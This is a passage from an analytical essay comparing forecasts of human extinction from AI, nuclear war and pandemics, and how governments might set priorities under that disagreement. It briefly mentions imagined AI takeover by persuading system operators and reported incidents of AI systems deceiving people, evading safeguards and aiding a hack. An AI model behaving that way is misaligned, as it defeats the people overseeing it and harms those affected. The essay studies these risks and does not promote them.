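If the evidence supports no particular probability, we should expect more than a wide spread between people's estimates. Individuals who recognise this should give wide ranges, and their answers should change when someone asks them again. People with more expertise should not agree more closely or give more accurate estimates than others.

Wide ranges are not unique to AI. In the study of accidental nuclear war, the upper limit for the yearly risk was 7,000 times the lower one. If those yearly rates stayed constant for a century, the total risk would be between 0.1 and 99.9 percent. The range in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's pandemic paper spans a factor of 5,000. Nobody seems to have surveyed people's personal ranges for AI catastrophe, but Carlsmith, one of the few to describe his own, got results from about 1 to 40 percent. His range is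 narrower than the other two, but the studies measured different events in different ways, so they don't show that AI is better understood.

Participants' AI estimates changed little in either the tournament or the 2023 collaboration, but the public's answers changed enormously when the response format changed from percentages to odds.

People may repeat an answer because they remember it or are defending a position they have argued for, so a stable answer need not be well founded. A better test would ask the same people again much later, in a different format, without showing them their earlier answers. Nobody seems to have done this for AI catastrophe.

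Experts also disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the middle half of the tournament's AI specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent, a factor of 48. They add that participants' written reasons rarely relied on quantitative models, especially about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. One participant imagined AI taking over critical systems by persuading their operators, while another imagined it going to space for resources and leaving Earth alone.

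But nuclear specialists also disagree widely about their own subject. The AI specialists' better record on recent progress suggests that expertise helps people predict how quickly AI will advance, though nobody can yet say whether it helps them predict what happens afterwards.

By these tests, AI is not a special case. Wide ranges and disagreement among specialists also occur with nuclear war, and carefully considered AI estimates have been more stable than the theory predicts. The quality of the evidence is a stronger reason to doubt any precise p(doom), and it can be compared directly across the risks.

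### How much evidence does each risk have?

The table shows what forecasters can use to estimate the chance of each disaster and the chance that it would kill everyone.

| | Pandemics | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past disasters | Many natural pandemics | One war with nuclear weapons, in 1945 | None on a comparable scale |
| Smaller events | Outbreaks and laboratory infections | Crises and false alarms | Hacking, deception and other misbehaviour by AI systems |
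| Theory | How diseases spread | Effects of explosions and smoke | None widely accepted |
| Human extinctions | None | None | None |

Natural pandemics have the best record of past cases. Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that epidemiologists debating COVID could study earlier outbreaks, infected populations and well-tested biology, while there is nothing similar to study for AI extinction. That record may explain why the tournament's specialists and superforecasters nearly agreed on the probability of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen.

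Evidence about engineered pandemics is weaker. Researchers can count past laboratory infections, but Rowe and Beard note that the estimated risk depends on whether they count per laboratory or per worker. One critic also objected that old accidents are a poor guide to the risk at laboratories with modern safety standards. The final step to extinction is still a guess. In one of their models, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that one in ten thousand global pandemics from laboratory research would cause an existential catastrophe.

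Nuclear forecasters can study crises such as the Cuban missile crisis, but they must decide which other incidents came close enough to war to count. Leaving out near misses makes the risk look too low, but including them requires judging how close each one came to war. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is also only limited evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the world would still have about a one in five chance of avoiding nuclear war for eighty years. The record is strong evidence only against yearly risks above about 3.7 percent, which would make the chance of avoiding war for that long less than 5 percent.

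A forecast can be wrong even when it is based on a record that looks regular. Rowe and Beard describe six earthquakes at Parkfield, California, that came about 22 years apart between 1857 and 1966. Seismologists predicted the next one for 1988, but it happened in 2004.

Rowe and Beard explain that researchers rely on expert surveys for AI because there are no past catastrophes to count. Researchers have more to study now than in 2018, including the examples Cotra mentions and the AI-powered hack of the model-sharing company Hugging Face that Harford mentions. Incidents like these are evidence about whether AI systems can evade control and do damage, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a failure could grow until it killed everyone.

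Forecasters cannot estimate the probability of human extinction from AI, nuclear war or pandemics by counting past cases. We could not be here to count an event that had killed everyone, so our survival so far is biased evidence about how often such events happen. Forecasters have to use smaller disasters to infer how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction.

AI risk may differ in kind from asteroid risk because it depends on what people do, but nuclear war and engineered pandemics also depend on human decisions. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that scientists can estimate the asteroid risk by assuming that nobody tries to deflect an asteroid. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies make their systems controllable partly to make them useful.

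The probability of an AI catastrophe is therefore harder to estimate than that of nuclear war or a pandemic, but the difference is one of degree. It is large for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, especially compared with natural pandemics, which have a historical frequency. It is much smaller for extinction, because the final step to extinction is a guess in every case. Engineered pandemics are probably the closest comparison, since they also depend on technology that is still improving and on people who have not yet tried to use it.

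## Does AI still come first when different people are asked?

People may be able to rank risks even when they can't say how large each one is. Those who rank AI first usually cite Ord, whose estimate for AI is three times his estimate for engineered pandemics and a hundred times that for nuclear war. Most other forecasters also put AI first for extinction by 2050 or later, but over the next few years, nuclear war comes first or ties with AI. The public tends to put nuclear war first. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the order depends on who answers and how fast they expect AI to progress.

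### The order by group, outcome and date

The table compares median estimates from the 2022 tournament and the public survey that ran alongside it. The specialist figures come from AI specialists for AI, nuclear specialists for nuclear war and biological specialists for pathogens. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Group | Outcome | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | First |
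|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | – | Nuclear war |
| Superforecasters | Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | – | AI |
| Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | AI |
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% | Nuclear war |
| Specialists | Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.02% | – | Tie |
| Specialists | Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.12% | – | AI |
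| Specialists | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | AI |
| Specialists | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% | AI |
| Public | Extinction by 2030 | 0.001% | 1% | – | Nuclear war |
| Public | Extinction by 2050 | 1% | 1% | – | Tie |
| Public | Extinction by 2100 | 2% | 2% | – | Tie |

In superforecasters' estimates, AI overtakes nuclear war as the more likely cause of extinction somewhere between 2030 and 2050. In 2022 they thought advanced AI was very unlikely to exist by 2030, so they saw little chance of AI killing everyone by then. Someone who now expects advanced AI sooner than the superforecasters did should also expect AI to overtake nuclear war sooner.

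There is less agreement about which risk comes second to AI. For extinction by 2100, specialists put engineered pathogens ahead of nuclear war, as Ord does, while superforecasters put pathogens well behind. But in the survey before the tournament, the superforecasters' estimate for pathogens was about ten times higher, which would have put pathogens slightly ahead of nuclear war.

### Why nuclear war leads for catastrophe and AI for extinction

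Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but AI extinction five times as likely as nuclear extinction. These estimates are consistent because the chance of extinction is the chance of a catastrophe times the chance that the catastrophe kills everyone:

AI: 2.13% × 18% ≈ 0.38%

Nuclear war: 4% × 1.9% ≈ 0.074%

On these figures, an AI catastrophe is less likely than a nuclear one, but if it happened, it would be about ten times as likely to leave no survivors. People might survive a nuclear war on remote islands that nobody would have a reason to bomb, but an AI system trying to eliminate people could keep looking for survivors.

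Some forecasters doubted that an AI system would go as far as killing everyone, and AI's lead as an extinction risk depends heavily on how likely that is. If superforecasters had thought that 3.5 percent of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, instead of 18 percent, they would have rated AI and nuclear war as equally likely to cause extinction.

Nuclear war's lead over AI for catastrophe is also fragile. The superforecasters' AI estimate would match their nuclear estimate if it rose by a factor of 1.9, and their poor record on AI progress since 2022 is a good reason for them to raise it by more than that. Counting every engineered pandemic as an AI catastrophe, on the assumption that AI would help make the pathogen, would not close the gap by itself, because the two medians add up to about 2.9 percent, compared with 4 percent for nuclear war.

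### Comparing each person's own estimates

The specialists' rows in the table have a flaw, because each figure comes from a different group. Suppose every AI specialist puts AI catastrophe at 12 percent and nuclear catastrophe at 16, while every nuclear specialist puts nuclear catastrophe at 8 percent and AI catastrophe at 6. Both groups think nuclear catastrophe is more likely. But a table that takes each group's figure for its own subject would put AI first, with 12 percent against 8, just because the AI specialists give higher estimates for both risks.

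This could easily happen in practice, since people who fear one risk tend to fear the others. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates for every risk. The superforecasters who did best at this put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088 percent, while superforecasters as a whole put nuclear extinction at 0.074 percent. Comparing those two figures would make AI seem hardly more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, but the first group probably put nuclear extinction below 0.074 percent.

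Medians can mislead even when the same people estimate both risks. In this invented example, the median is higher for AI, but two of the three people think nuclear war is more likely.

| | AI | Nuclear war | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1% | 2% | Nuclear war |
| Ben | 3% | 4% | Nuclear war |
| Carla | 5% | 0.5% | AI |
| Median | 3% | 2% | AI |

A sounder method is to compare the risks within each person's answers and count how many people put each one first. Anyone could do this with the tournament's individual forecasts, but nobody seems to have published such a count. The closest substitutes are the medians for all participants, which were 1 percent for AI extinction by 2100 and 0.1 percent for nuclear extinction. Most participants probably put AI first, because that gap is tenfold and people who gave a higher estimate for one risk tended to give a higher estimate for the other.

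Before and after the tournament, the organisers also asked participants to compare the risks directly by dividing up three resources: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. Superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share every time, except in the final survey, when superforecasters gave nuclear war the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest.

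The two groups agreed that AI should get the most *extra* help, even though the AI specialists' median for AI extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. A likely reason for the exception is that superforecasters thought nuclear war deserved more money overall but that AI was more underfunded at the time. People also consider how much good the money would do, so these answers are not a pure ranking of the risks.

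Members of the public think nuclear war is more likely than AI to cause human extinction. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list, and 42 percent picked nuclear war and 4 percent picked AI. In a YouGov poll the same year, 70 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that nuclear war would end the human race, compared with 44 percent for AI, which came seventh out of nine threats, behind asteroids.

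Neither poll set a deadline, so the tie at 2 percent in the tournament's public survey may be weak evidence of which risk people think is larger. Someone with no exact figure in mind can easily write the same small number twice and still clearly consider one risk larger when asked to choose.

Those polls are three years old, but in mid-2026 the public still expected less harm from AI than specialists did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median member of the public put the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 at 35 percent, compared with 62 percent for the median expert and 70 percent for the median superforecaster.

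### What experts answered in 2026

That survey, the ninth wave of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, using the tournament's definition, under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

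The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' median answers without either assumption.

| AI catastrophe | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Both the worried and the relaxed forecasters thought faster progress would raise the risk, because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about the effect of a smaller disaster, which some expected to frighten governments into imposing safeguards before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

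The institute calculated AI's share for each expert, and the median was about 67 percent for rapid progress and 30 percent for slow progress. These shares allow a comparison within each person's answers, which the published tournament medians do not.

At least half of the experts gave AI a share of 67 percent or more in the rapid case. Any share above half is larger than the shares of all other causes combined, so at least half of the experts put AI first.

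With a 30 percent share, AI could still come first, but only if no other cause had more than 30 percent. The remaining 70 percent would then have to be spread over at least three causes. In 2022, the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more than twice as likely as one from all pathogens, natural and engineered, which suggests that the risk isn't spread so evenly. If the experts divide the non-AI risk in roughly the same way, nuclear war would have over 40 percent of the total and come first in the slow case.

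AI's rank seems to change almost entirely because the estimated risk from AI changes. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, which leaves about 5 percent for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the estimates were 2 percent for AI and 30 percent for its share of the total risk. Those imply a total of nearly 7 percent, which again leaves about 5 percent for other causes. This is rough arithmetic with medians, but it suggests that experts expect about the same danger from other causes however fast AI progresses.

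Without either assumption, the experts' medians for 2100 were 5 percent for AI and 10 percent for any cause. That would make the risk from AI as large as all other risks combined, and therefore the largest single risk. The slow case has also become harder to believe since the survey closed, because an AI system that solves famous open problems in mathematics is already more than a capable assistant. But the rapid case also requires AI to master physical work by 2030, so doubting the slow case does not mean accepting the rapid one.

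The 5 percent is less than half of the 12 percent that the tournament's AI specialists gave in 2022, despite four years of fast progress. The two groups contain different people, and many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism, so the lower figure is weak evidence that experts have become less worried.

### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the AI forecasting project that Harford describes. It started with four models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and gives probabilities with a short explanation, according to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

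The table gives the median of the four models' forecasts on 10 September and, for comparison, the AI share that the LEAP experts' medians imply.

| Deadline | AI catastrophe | Any catastrophe | AI's share, models | AI's share, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 25% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 43% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 71% | 48% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 65% | 50% |

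Harford quotes a slightly lower AIRO figure for 2050, below 5 percent, which may come from a different week.

In the models' forecasts, as in the superforecasters' in 2022, other dangers make up most of the risk at first, and AI makes up most of it later. The launch figures don't separate nuclear war from the other causes, so they don't show which single risk is largest in the early years. After 2030 there is little doubt that it is AI, which makes up well over half of the total.

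Without AI, the models' and the experts' totals are close, at 2.5 percent and 2.2 percent by 2050. The models' figure for AI is three times the experts'.

The models also gave higher risk estimates when they assumed faster AI progress. They forecast the highest score that any AI model would reach by March 2027 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the median from 0.47 to about 0.67 percent, just above the 0.63 percent left for all other causes.

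### Is the models' agreement evidence?

The four forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra), a factor of five. The median was 6 percent, so the middle two forecasts average 6 percent. Since neither can be above 7.5 percent, neither can be below 4.5 percent. Every model except Opus 5 therefore gave between 4.5 and 7.5 percent.

Four forecasts should have a narrower range than a hundred, but this range is narrow even for four. If four people's estimates varied as much as the tournament participants' estimates of AI extinction, they would fall within a factor of five of each other only about 1% of the time. This comparison slightly overstates how unusual the range is, because people probably disagree less about catastrophe than about extinction.

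Agreement is good evidence only if the forecasters could easily have made different mistakes. Statisticians measure this by the correlation between their errors. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, their average is worth as much as the average of this many independent forecasters:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Four models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to about 1.1, so three of the four add almost nothing.

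The correlation is probably high. Two companies made all four models and most likely trained them on much of the same text, including years of argument about p(doom). The models can also look up the same published estimates online before they answer, including the Forecasting Research Institute's own. Some of what they find will be wrong. The institute's launch post, for example, repeats the mistake of treating Amodei's 25 percent as a chance of human extinction.

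The models gave 6 percent for 2050, though, compared with about 2 percent from the experts, so they have not simply copied the experts. Models from the same company also sometimes disagree. Fable 5.1 must have given at least 4.5 percent, three times as much as Opus 5.

In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test, which is some evidence that models can forecast well. But success on questions that resolve soon is no better evidence of accuracy about 2050 for a model than for a person. Together, the models' forecasts add about as much evidence as one more well-informed opinion that AI will be the largest risk after 2030, and their narrow range does not show that the true probability lies within it.

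A better test of independence would compare the models' errors on questions whose answers are now known. If the models tend to be wrong in the same direction, their agreement about AI is weak evidence.

### Lists that measure something else

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a list of 17 threats to human health this century. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission judged that only two of them could cause human extinction: nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious use of AI. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely before 2100. It also left out "mirror life", artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any yet and it is too early to estimate the danger.

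This adds little independent support for ranking AI and nuclear war above pandemics. Anderson traces the commission's estimates of AI extinction, 0.4 and 3 percent, to the 2022 tournament. Those figures cover extinction by AI of any kind, including systems nobody controls, so they don't match a category limited to malicious use. The commission also counts biological weapons made with AI under AI, which leaves only natural pandemics to compare with it.

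For the other 15 threats, the commission estimated the gap in years of healthy life between the best and worst plausible futures up to 2100. Obesity had the largest gap, at 23.1 billion years, equivalent to about 46 COVID-19 pandemics.

A rough calculation puts AI on the same scale. If extinction took 40 years of healthy life from each of eight billion people, the total loss would be 320 billion years. Multiplying that by the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent gives an expected loss of 1.2 billion years, and the AI specialists' 3 percent gives 9.6 billion. AI's expected loss would exceed obesity's only if the chance of extinction were above about 7 percent. But the calculation leaves out AI disasters that some people survive, and everyone who would have been born later.

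In the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey, more than 1,300 experts ranked extreme weather as the most worrying risk of the next ten years and harmful effects of AI as the fifth. They were mostly thinking of lost jobs and military misuse, and the forum's report does not mention human extinction.

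## How should priorities be set when estimates disagree this much?

Suppose a government asks ten advisers how likely AI and nuclear war are to cause human extinction this century. All ten put nuclear war at 0.5 percent. Eight put AI at 0.1 percent, and the other two put it at 30 percent. The median for AI is 0.1 percent, a fifth of the nuclear figure, but the mean is 6.08 percent, about twelve times the nuclear figure. If the government used the mean, it would rank AI above nuclear war even though eight of the ten advisers rank nuclear war higher.

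The median shows what a typical adviser thinks, but a government choosing between two risks needs to know how much danger it can remove by spending on each.

### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a government has enough money to cut the risk of extinction from either nuclear war or AI by a tenth. Spending it on nuclear war lowers the chance of extinction by 0.05 percentage points. Spending it on AI lowers the chance by 0.01 points if the true AI risk is 0.1 percent, and by 3 points if it is 30 percent.

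Let *c* be the government's credence, or degree of belief, that 30 percent is the right figure for AI. Spending on AI removes more danger when

c × 30% + (1 − c) × 0.1% > 0.5%

This holds when *c* is greater than 0.4 ÷ 29.9, or about 1.3 percent. Giving all ten advisers equal weight makes *c* 20 percent, about fifteen times that threshold. The government could be 98 percent sure that the alarmed advisers are wrong and still remove more danger by spending on AI.

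The value of human survival cancels out of the formula because both disasters would have the same result. That value would matter if the government were choosing between preventing extinction and building hospitals.

Officials may not use probabilities this way at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, mentions that Lina Khan called a p(doom) of 15 percent techno-optimistic when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. In the ten-adviser example, 15 percent would make AI thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war.

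### What learning the truth would be worth

The government could also pay for research before deciding. The table shows how many percentage points of extinction risk each plan removes. The last column assumes a 20 percent chance that the high estimate is correct.

| Plan | If AI risk is 0.1% | If AI risk is 30% | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund AI | 0.01 | 3 | 0.608 |
| Fund nuclear war | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
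| Learn the truth, then fund the better option | 0.05 | 3 | 0.64 |

The advisers' enormous disagreement hardly matters to this decision, because learning the truth would raise the expected benefit only from 0.608 to 0.64 points, or by about 5 percent. The decision would change only if the AI risk turned out to be low, and switching to nuclear war prevention would then gain just 0.04 points.

Learning the truth would matter much more to a government that gave the high estimate a credence of 1.3 percent. AI and nuclear war would then look like equally good priorities, and learning the truth would raise the expected benefit by 79 percent.

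In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that estimates of total existential risk depend heavily on the few largest risks, which are among the least understood, and that improving those estimates should be a priority. In Ord's own figures, replacing his 10 percent for AI with Fodor's 0.05 percent would lower the total risk over the next century from about 17 percent to about 7 percent. Removing nuclear war completely would lower it by about 0.1 percentage points. In the ten-adviser example, the average total is 6.58 percent, and 6 percentage points of that come from two advisers' answers to one question.

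Ord's argument is compatible with the 5 percent result, which covers only how to divide a fixed budget. A government that also has to set the budget's size would want to know whether the total risk is 0.6 percent or 30.5 percent.

### The most probable cause and the next unit of money

AI could be the most probable cause of extinction and still not be the best use of extra money. The benefit of extra spending is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the proportion of that probability the spending removes, and that proportion may differ widely between risks. *A critique of The Precipice* makes this point against Ord's ranking. It argues that scientists understand biological risks fairly well, but nobody has a precise account of how an AI disaster would unfold, which makes it harder to know what would prevent one.

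Suppose the government's money still removes a tenth of the nuclear risk but a smaller share of the AI risk.

| Share of AI risk removed | Credence AI needs to come first | First at 20% credence | Gain from learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | AI | 5% |
| 2% | 8% | AI | 32% |
| 1% | 16% | AI | 64% |
| 0.5% | 33% | Nuclear war | 40% |

If all ten advisers get equal weight, nuclear war comes first only if money is at least about twelve times as effective against it as against AI catastrophe. A difference that large is possible, since governments have decades of experience with arms control and almost none with controlling advanced AI. Learning the truth about AI risk becomes far more valuable as the two options get closer in expected benefit.

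Spending may also do the least to reduce AI risk when that risk is highest. Many people with very high estimates think the technical problems are too hard to solve in time, and someone who believes that disaster is 99.99 percent certain whatever anyone does has no reason to fund its prevention. If spending would remove a tenth of the AI risk when that risk is 0.1 percent, but less than 0.7 percent of it when the risk is 30 percent, preventing nuclear war takes priority even though the average estimate for AI is still 6.08 percent.

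Existing funding matters too, because people usually fund the most promising projects first, so additional money tends to achieve less. If we assume for simplicity that every doubling of spending removes the same proportion of a risk, the benefit of the next dollar is proportional to the risk's probability divided by current spending on it. With the average estimates, the next dollar should go to AI until AI receives twelve times as much money as nuclear war, and to nuclear war after that.

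Effort also includes people's working time, which is harder to move between causes than money. An arms-control negotiator with twenty years of contacts in Moscow may prevent more harm by staying in the job, even if AI is the larger risk.

### Two advisers against eight

Under the expected-value calculation, two people can overrule eight, and one person with a fairly mild estimate could do the same. If nine advisers put AI at 0.1 percent and the tenth said 5 percent out of modesty, the mean would be 0.59 percent. AI would still come first, so the tenth adviser's answer could decide the budget.

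A few alarmed advocates could make the same claim for any cause. If two of the ten advisers put extinction by alien invasion at 30 percent and the rest said 0.1 percent, alien invasion would tie with AI. An adviser who knew the government used the mean could also exaggerate to win money for a favourite cause.

But *c* is the government's own credence, and the government doesn't have to give every adviser a tenth of the weight. It can ask what the alarmed advisers know that the others don't, and whether their past forecasts on related questions were good. It can also check whether they reached their views independently, because two advisers who learned the same argument from the same book provide little more evidence than one.

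After these checks, the government can reasonably be more than 99 percent sure that the advisers who fear aliens are wrong, because astronomers have found no sign of aliens. It is harder to be that sure about AI, because AI specialists forecast recent progress better than superforecasters did, and AI systems have already deceived people and evaded safeguards. Neither fact shows that the 30 percent estimate is right, but the threshold is only a 1.3 percent credence in it.

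The other answers need the same scrutiny, since some of the eight may have written 0.1 percent to mean "practically zero", which would make an AI catastrophe even less likely on their view. The example also makes nuclear war look better understood than it is, because real nuclear specialists disagree widely. A fair comparison would include the most alarmed views about nuclear war as well as those about AI. If two of the ten had put nuclear war at 10 percent, its mean would be 2.4 percent, and the alarmed view of AI would need a credence of 7.7 percent, instead of 1.3 percent, for AI to match it.

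### The optimizer's curse

A cause can also reach the top of a list because its benefits were overestimated. Suppose one programme would save 350 lives and another 400, but an analyst overestimates the first by 100 and the second by 10. The analyst chooses the first, expecting it to save 450 lives, and is disappointed when it saves 350. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people should expect such disappointment even if their estimates are unbiased, because an overestimated option is more likely to come first.

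The optimizer's curse favours options that people know little about. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a choice among 30 charity programmes. Half were well studied and half were speculative, with errors in their estimated benefits four times as large, but the true benefits of both kinds came from the same distribution. The best-looking programme was speculative in 93 percent of the simulations, and choosing it was usually a mistake. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raises this worry about AI safety research, whose value is much less certain than the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash.

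The mean of 6.08 percent uses all ten advisers' answers, not just the highest. The curse applies when the government compares AI with other causes and chooses the one with the highest mean. It also applies if the government asked about AI only because somebody else had already ranked it first.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the analyst's prior, and to move unreliable estimates further:

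adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior

α = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

In titotal's simulation, the true benefits have a standard deviation of 100 lives. Errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50 for well-studied programmes, so α, the weight given to the estimate, is 0.8. With a prior of zero, an estimate of 250 lives is corrected to 200. For speculative programmes, the errors have a standard deviation of 200, so α is 0.2 and the same estimate is corrected to 50. After this correction, the simulated charity evaluator chose correctly about 75 percent of the time.

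Using the same weights for the ten advisers, with 0.2 for AI and 0.8 for nuclear war, gives 1.2 percent for AI and 0.4 percent for nuclear war. AI still ranks first, but its figure is now three times the one for nuclear war instead of twelve times.

Estimates of extinction risk tend to be wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed amount, so it makes more sense to adjust their logarithms. Suppose the prior is 0.1 percent for both risks and true risks typically differ from it by a factor of 10. Suppose also that estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 10 for nuclear war and 100 for AI. The adjusted figures are then nearly equal, at 0.23 percent for AI and 0.22 percent for nuclear war.

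But those figures are medians of distributions that are still very wide, and expected value depends on the means. The means are about 1.7 percent for AI and 0.8 percent for nuclear war, so the figure for AI is still about twice as high. Much of that difference comes from the prior, which has a mean of 1.2 percent before the government hears from any adviser. Someone who started with a lower or narrower prior for AI could reasonably put nuclear war first.

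titotal's *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high* describes a much larger effect. In this simulation, a researcher ranks 100 threats, most with true probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100,000, and typically misjudges each by a factor of 100. The estimate for the top threat is usually more than 50,000 times too high. A commenter objected that real threats must differ from one another by more than that, and that the errors were probably too large. When titotal changed both assumptions, the typical overestimate was still more than a hundredfold.

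These results depend on how rare serious threats are. In the original simulation, only about one threat in 100,000 has a true probability above 1 percent, so an estimate of 5 percent is almost certainly far too high. titotal chose the scale to make the simulated estimates resemble published ones, which is reasonable only if real errors are as large as the simulated ones. The commenter also pointed out that combining many people's estimates reduces the noise, but this doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, and titotal suspects that people who worry about existential risk influenced one another.

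Nobody can measure how much the true risks of extinction vary or how large the errors in the estimates are, so any correction is a guess. The charity evaluator GiveWell makes a rougher adjustment for one programme, deworming, multiplying its apparent benefit by 0.13 because most of the evidence comes from a single experiment. The same discount would reduce the AI figure from 6.08 to 0.79 percent, which is still above 0.5 percent. But there are no experiments on extinction by AI, so a sceptic could reasonably want a larger discount. The curse is a good reason to doubt the size of AI's lead but a weaker reason to reverse the order.

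### If the probability is a range

All these calculations require deciding how much credence to give each estimate. A government that considers any such credence arbitrary could instead say that the AI risk lies between 0.1 and 30 percent. It then needs a different decision rule, and the available rules give different answers.

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several decision rules using a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28 and 70 percent. A person can choose among six bets. To maximise expected value, they would have to pick one bet if the chance of heads is below 40 percent, another if it is between 40 and 67 percent, and a third if it is higher, but they don't know which of these ranges the chance falls in.

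**Maximin** picks the option with the best worst case. In Troffaes's example, that is a bet that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The government's choice depends on whether it counts the risk its money removes or the risk that remains. If it counts the risk removed, the worst case is 0.01 percentage points for AI and 0.05 for nuclear war, so nuclear war comes first. If it counts the risk that remains, the worst case is an AI risk of 30 percent. Spending on AI risk would then leave a total risk of 27.5 percent, and spending on nuclear risk would leave 30.45 percent, so AI comes first.

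The second version is closer to the standard rule, which compares final outcomes. A minister who has to show that the money achieved something might still prefer the first. Neither version accounts for how plausible the worst case is.

**Maximality** rejects an option only if another is better under every probability in the range. Nuclear war is the better priority if the AI risk is below 0.5 percent, and AI is the better priority if it is above. The range includes probabilities on both sides of that threshold, so maximality doesn't rank the two and the government may choose either. Narrowing the range would produce a ranking only if the whole range then fell on one side of 0.5 percent.

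Critics of imprecise probabilities complain that being unable to compare some options paralyses decision-makers. *Imprecise Probabilities* argues that this inability is the purpose of the theory, not a defect. That is a fair defence of the theory as a description of belief, but it leaves the government without advice. The problem gets worse with more options. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) gives an example with five options in which maximality eliminates only one. It proposes using regret to produce a shortlist of a fixed length.

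Under **minimax regret**, the government works out how much it could lose by choosing each option instead of the other, then picks the one with the smaller maximum loss. If it funds work on AI risk and that risk is only 0.1 percent, it loses 0.04 points. If it funds work on preventing nuclear war and the AI risk is 30 percent, it loses 2.95 points. It should therefore choose AI under this rule. If it can split the money, it minimises its largest possible loss by giving AI 98.7 percent.

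Minimax regret has some appeal as a compromise, because funding AI wastes very little if the eight sceptical advisers are right, while funding work to prevent nuclear war would be a terrible mistake if the two alarmed advisers are right. But it is even easier to exploit than the mean, because it ignores how many people hold each view. With the bottom of the range at 0.1 percent, it favours AI whenever the top is above 0.9 percent, even if only one adviser in a thousand gave an answer that high.

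Ranges also complicate the case for research. The mathematician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, roughly, free information has positive expected value for someone with precise probabilities. *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that this result partly fails for ranges, because new evidence can widen a range.

A simpler approach is to keep one probability and record how easily it would change. A reply to *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* recommends trying this before using imprecise probabilities. The government could report an AI risk of 6 percent and add that this would fall to 0.1 percent if it stopped believing two of its advisers. Officials would then have a number to use and know what to investigate.

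### Precaution

Precautionary arguments are another basis for acting without a precise probability. On this view, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against something that could cause grave and irreversible harm.

Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion with an economic model in which a benevolent planner weighs the faster growth that advanced AI could bring against the chance that it destroys humanity. Even when that chance is low, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce it, and might prefer not to build such AI if some risk would always remain. The planner would accept the remaining risk only if people's wellbeing could keep rising without limit as they grew richer, and even then would spend heavily on safety.

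The model supports spending more on AI safety than the world does now. It doesn't show that reducing AI risk should take priority over preventing nuclear war, because extinction by nuclear war would be just as irreversible.

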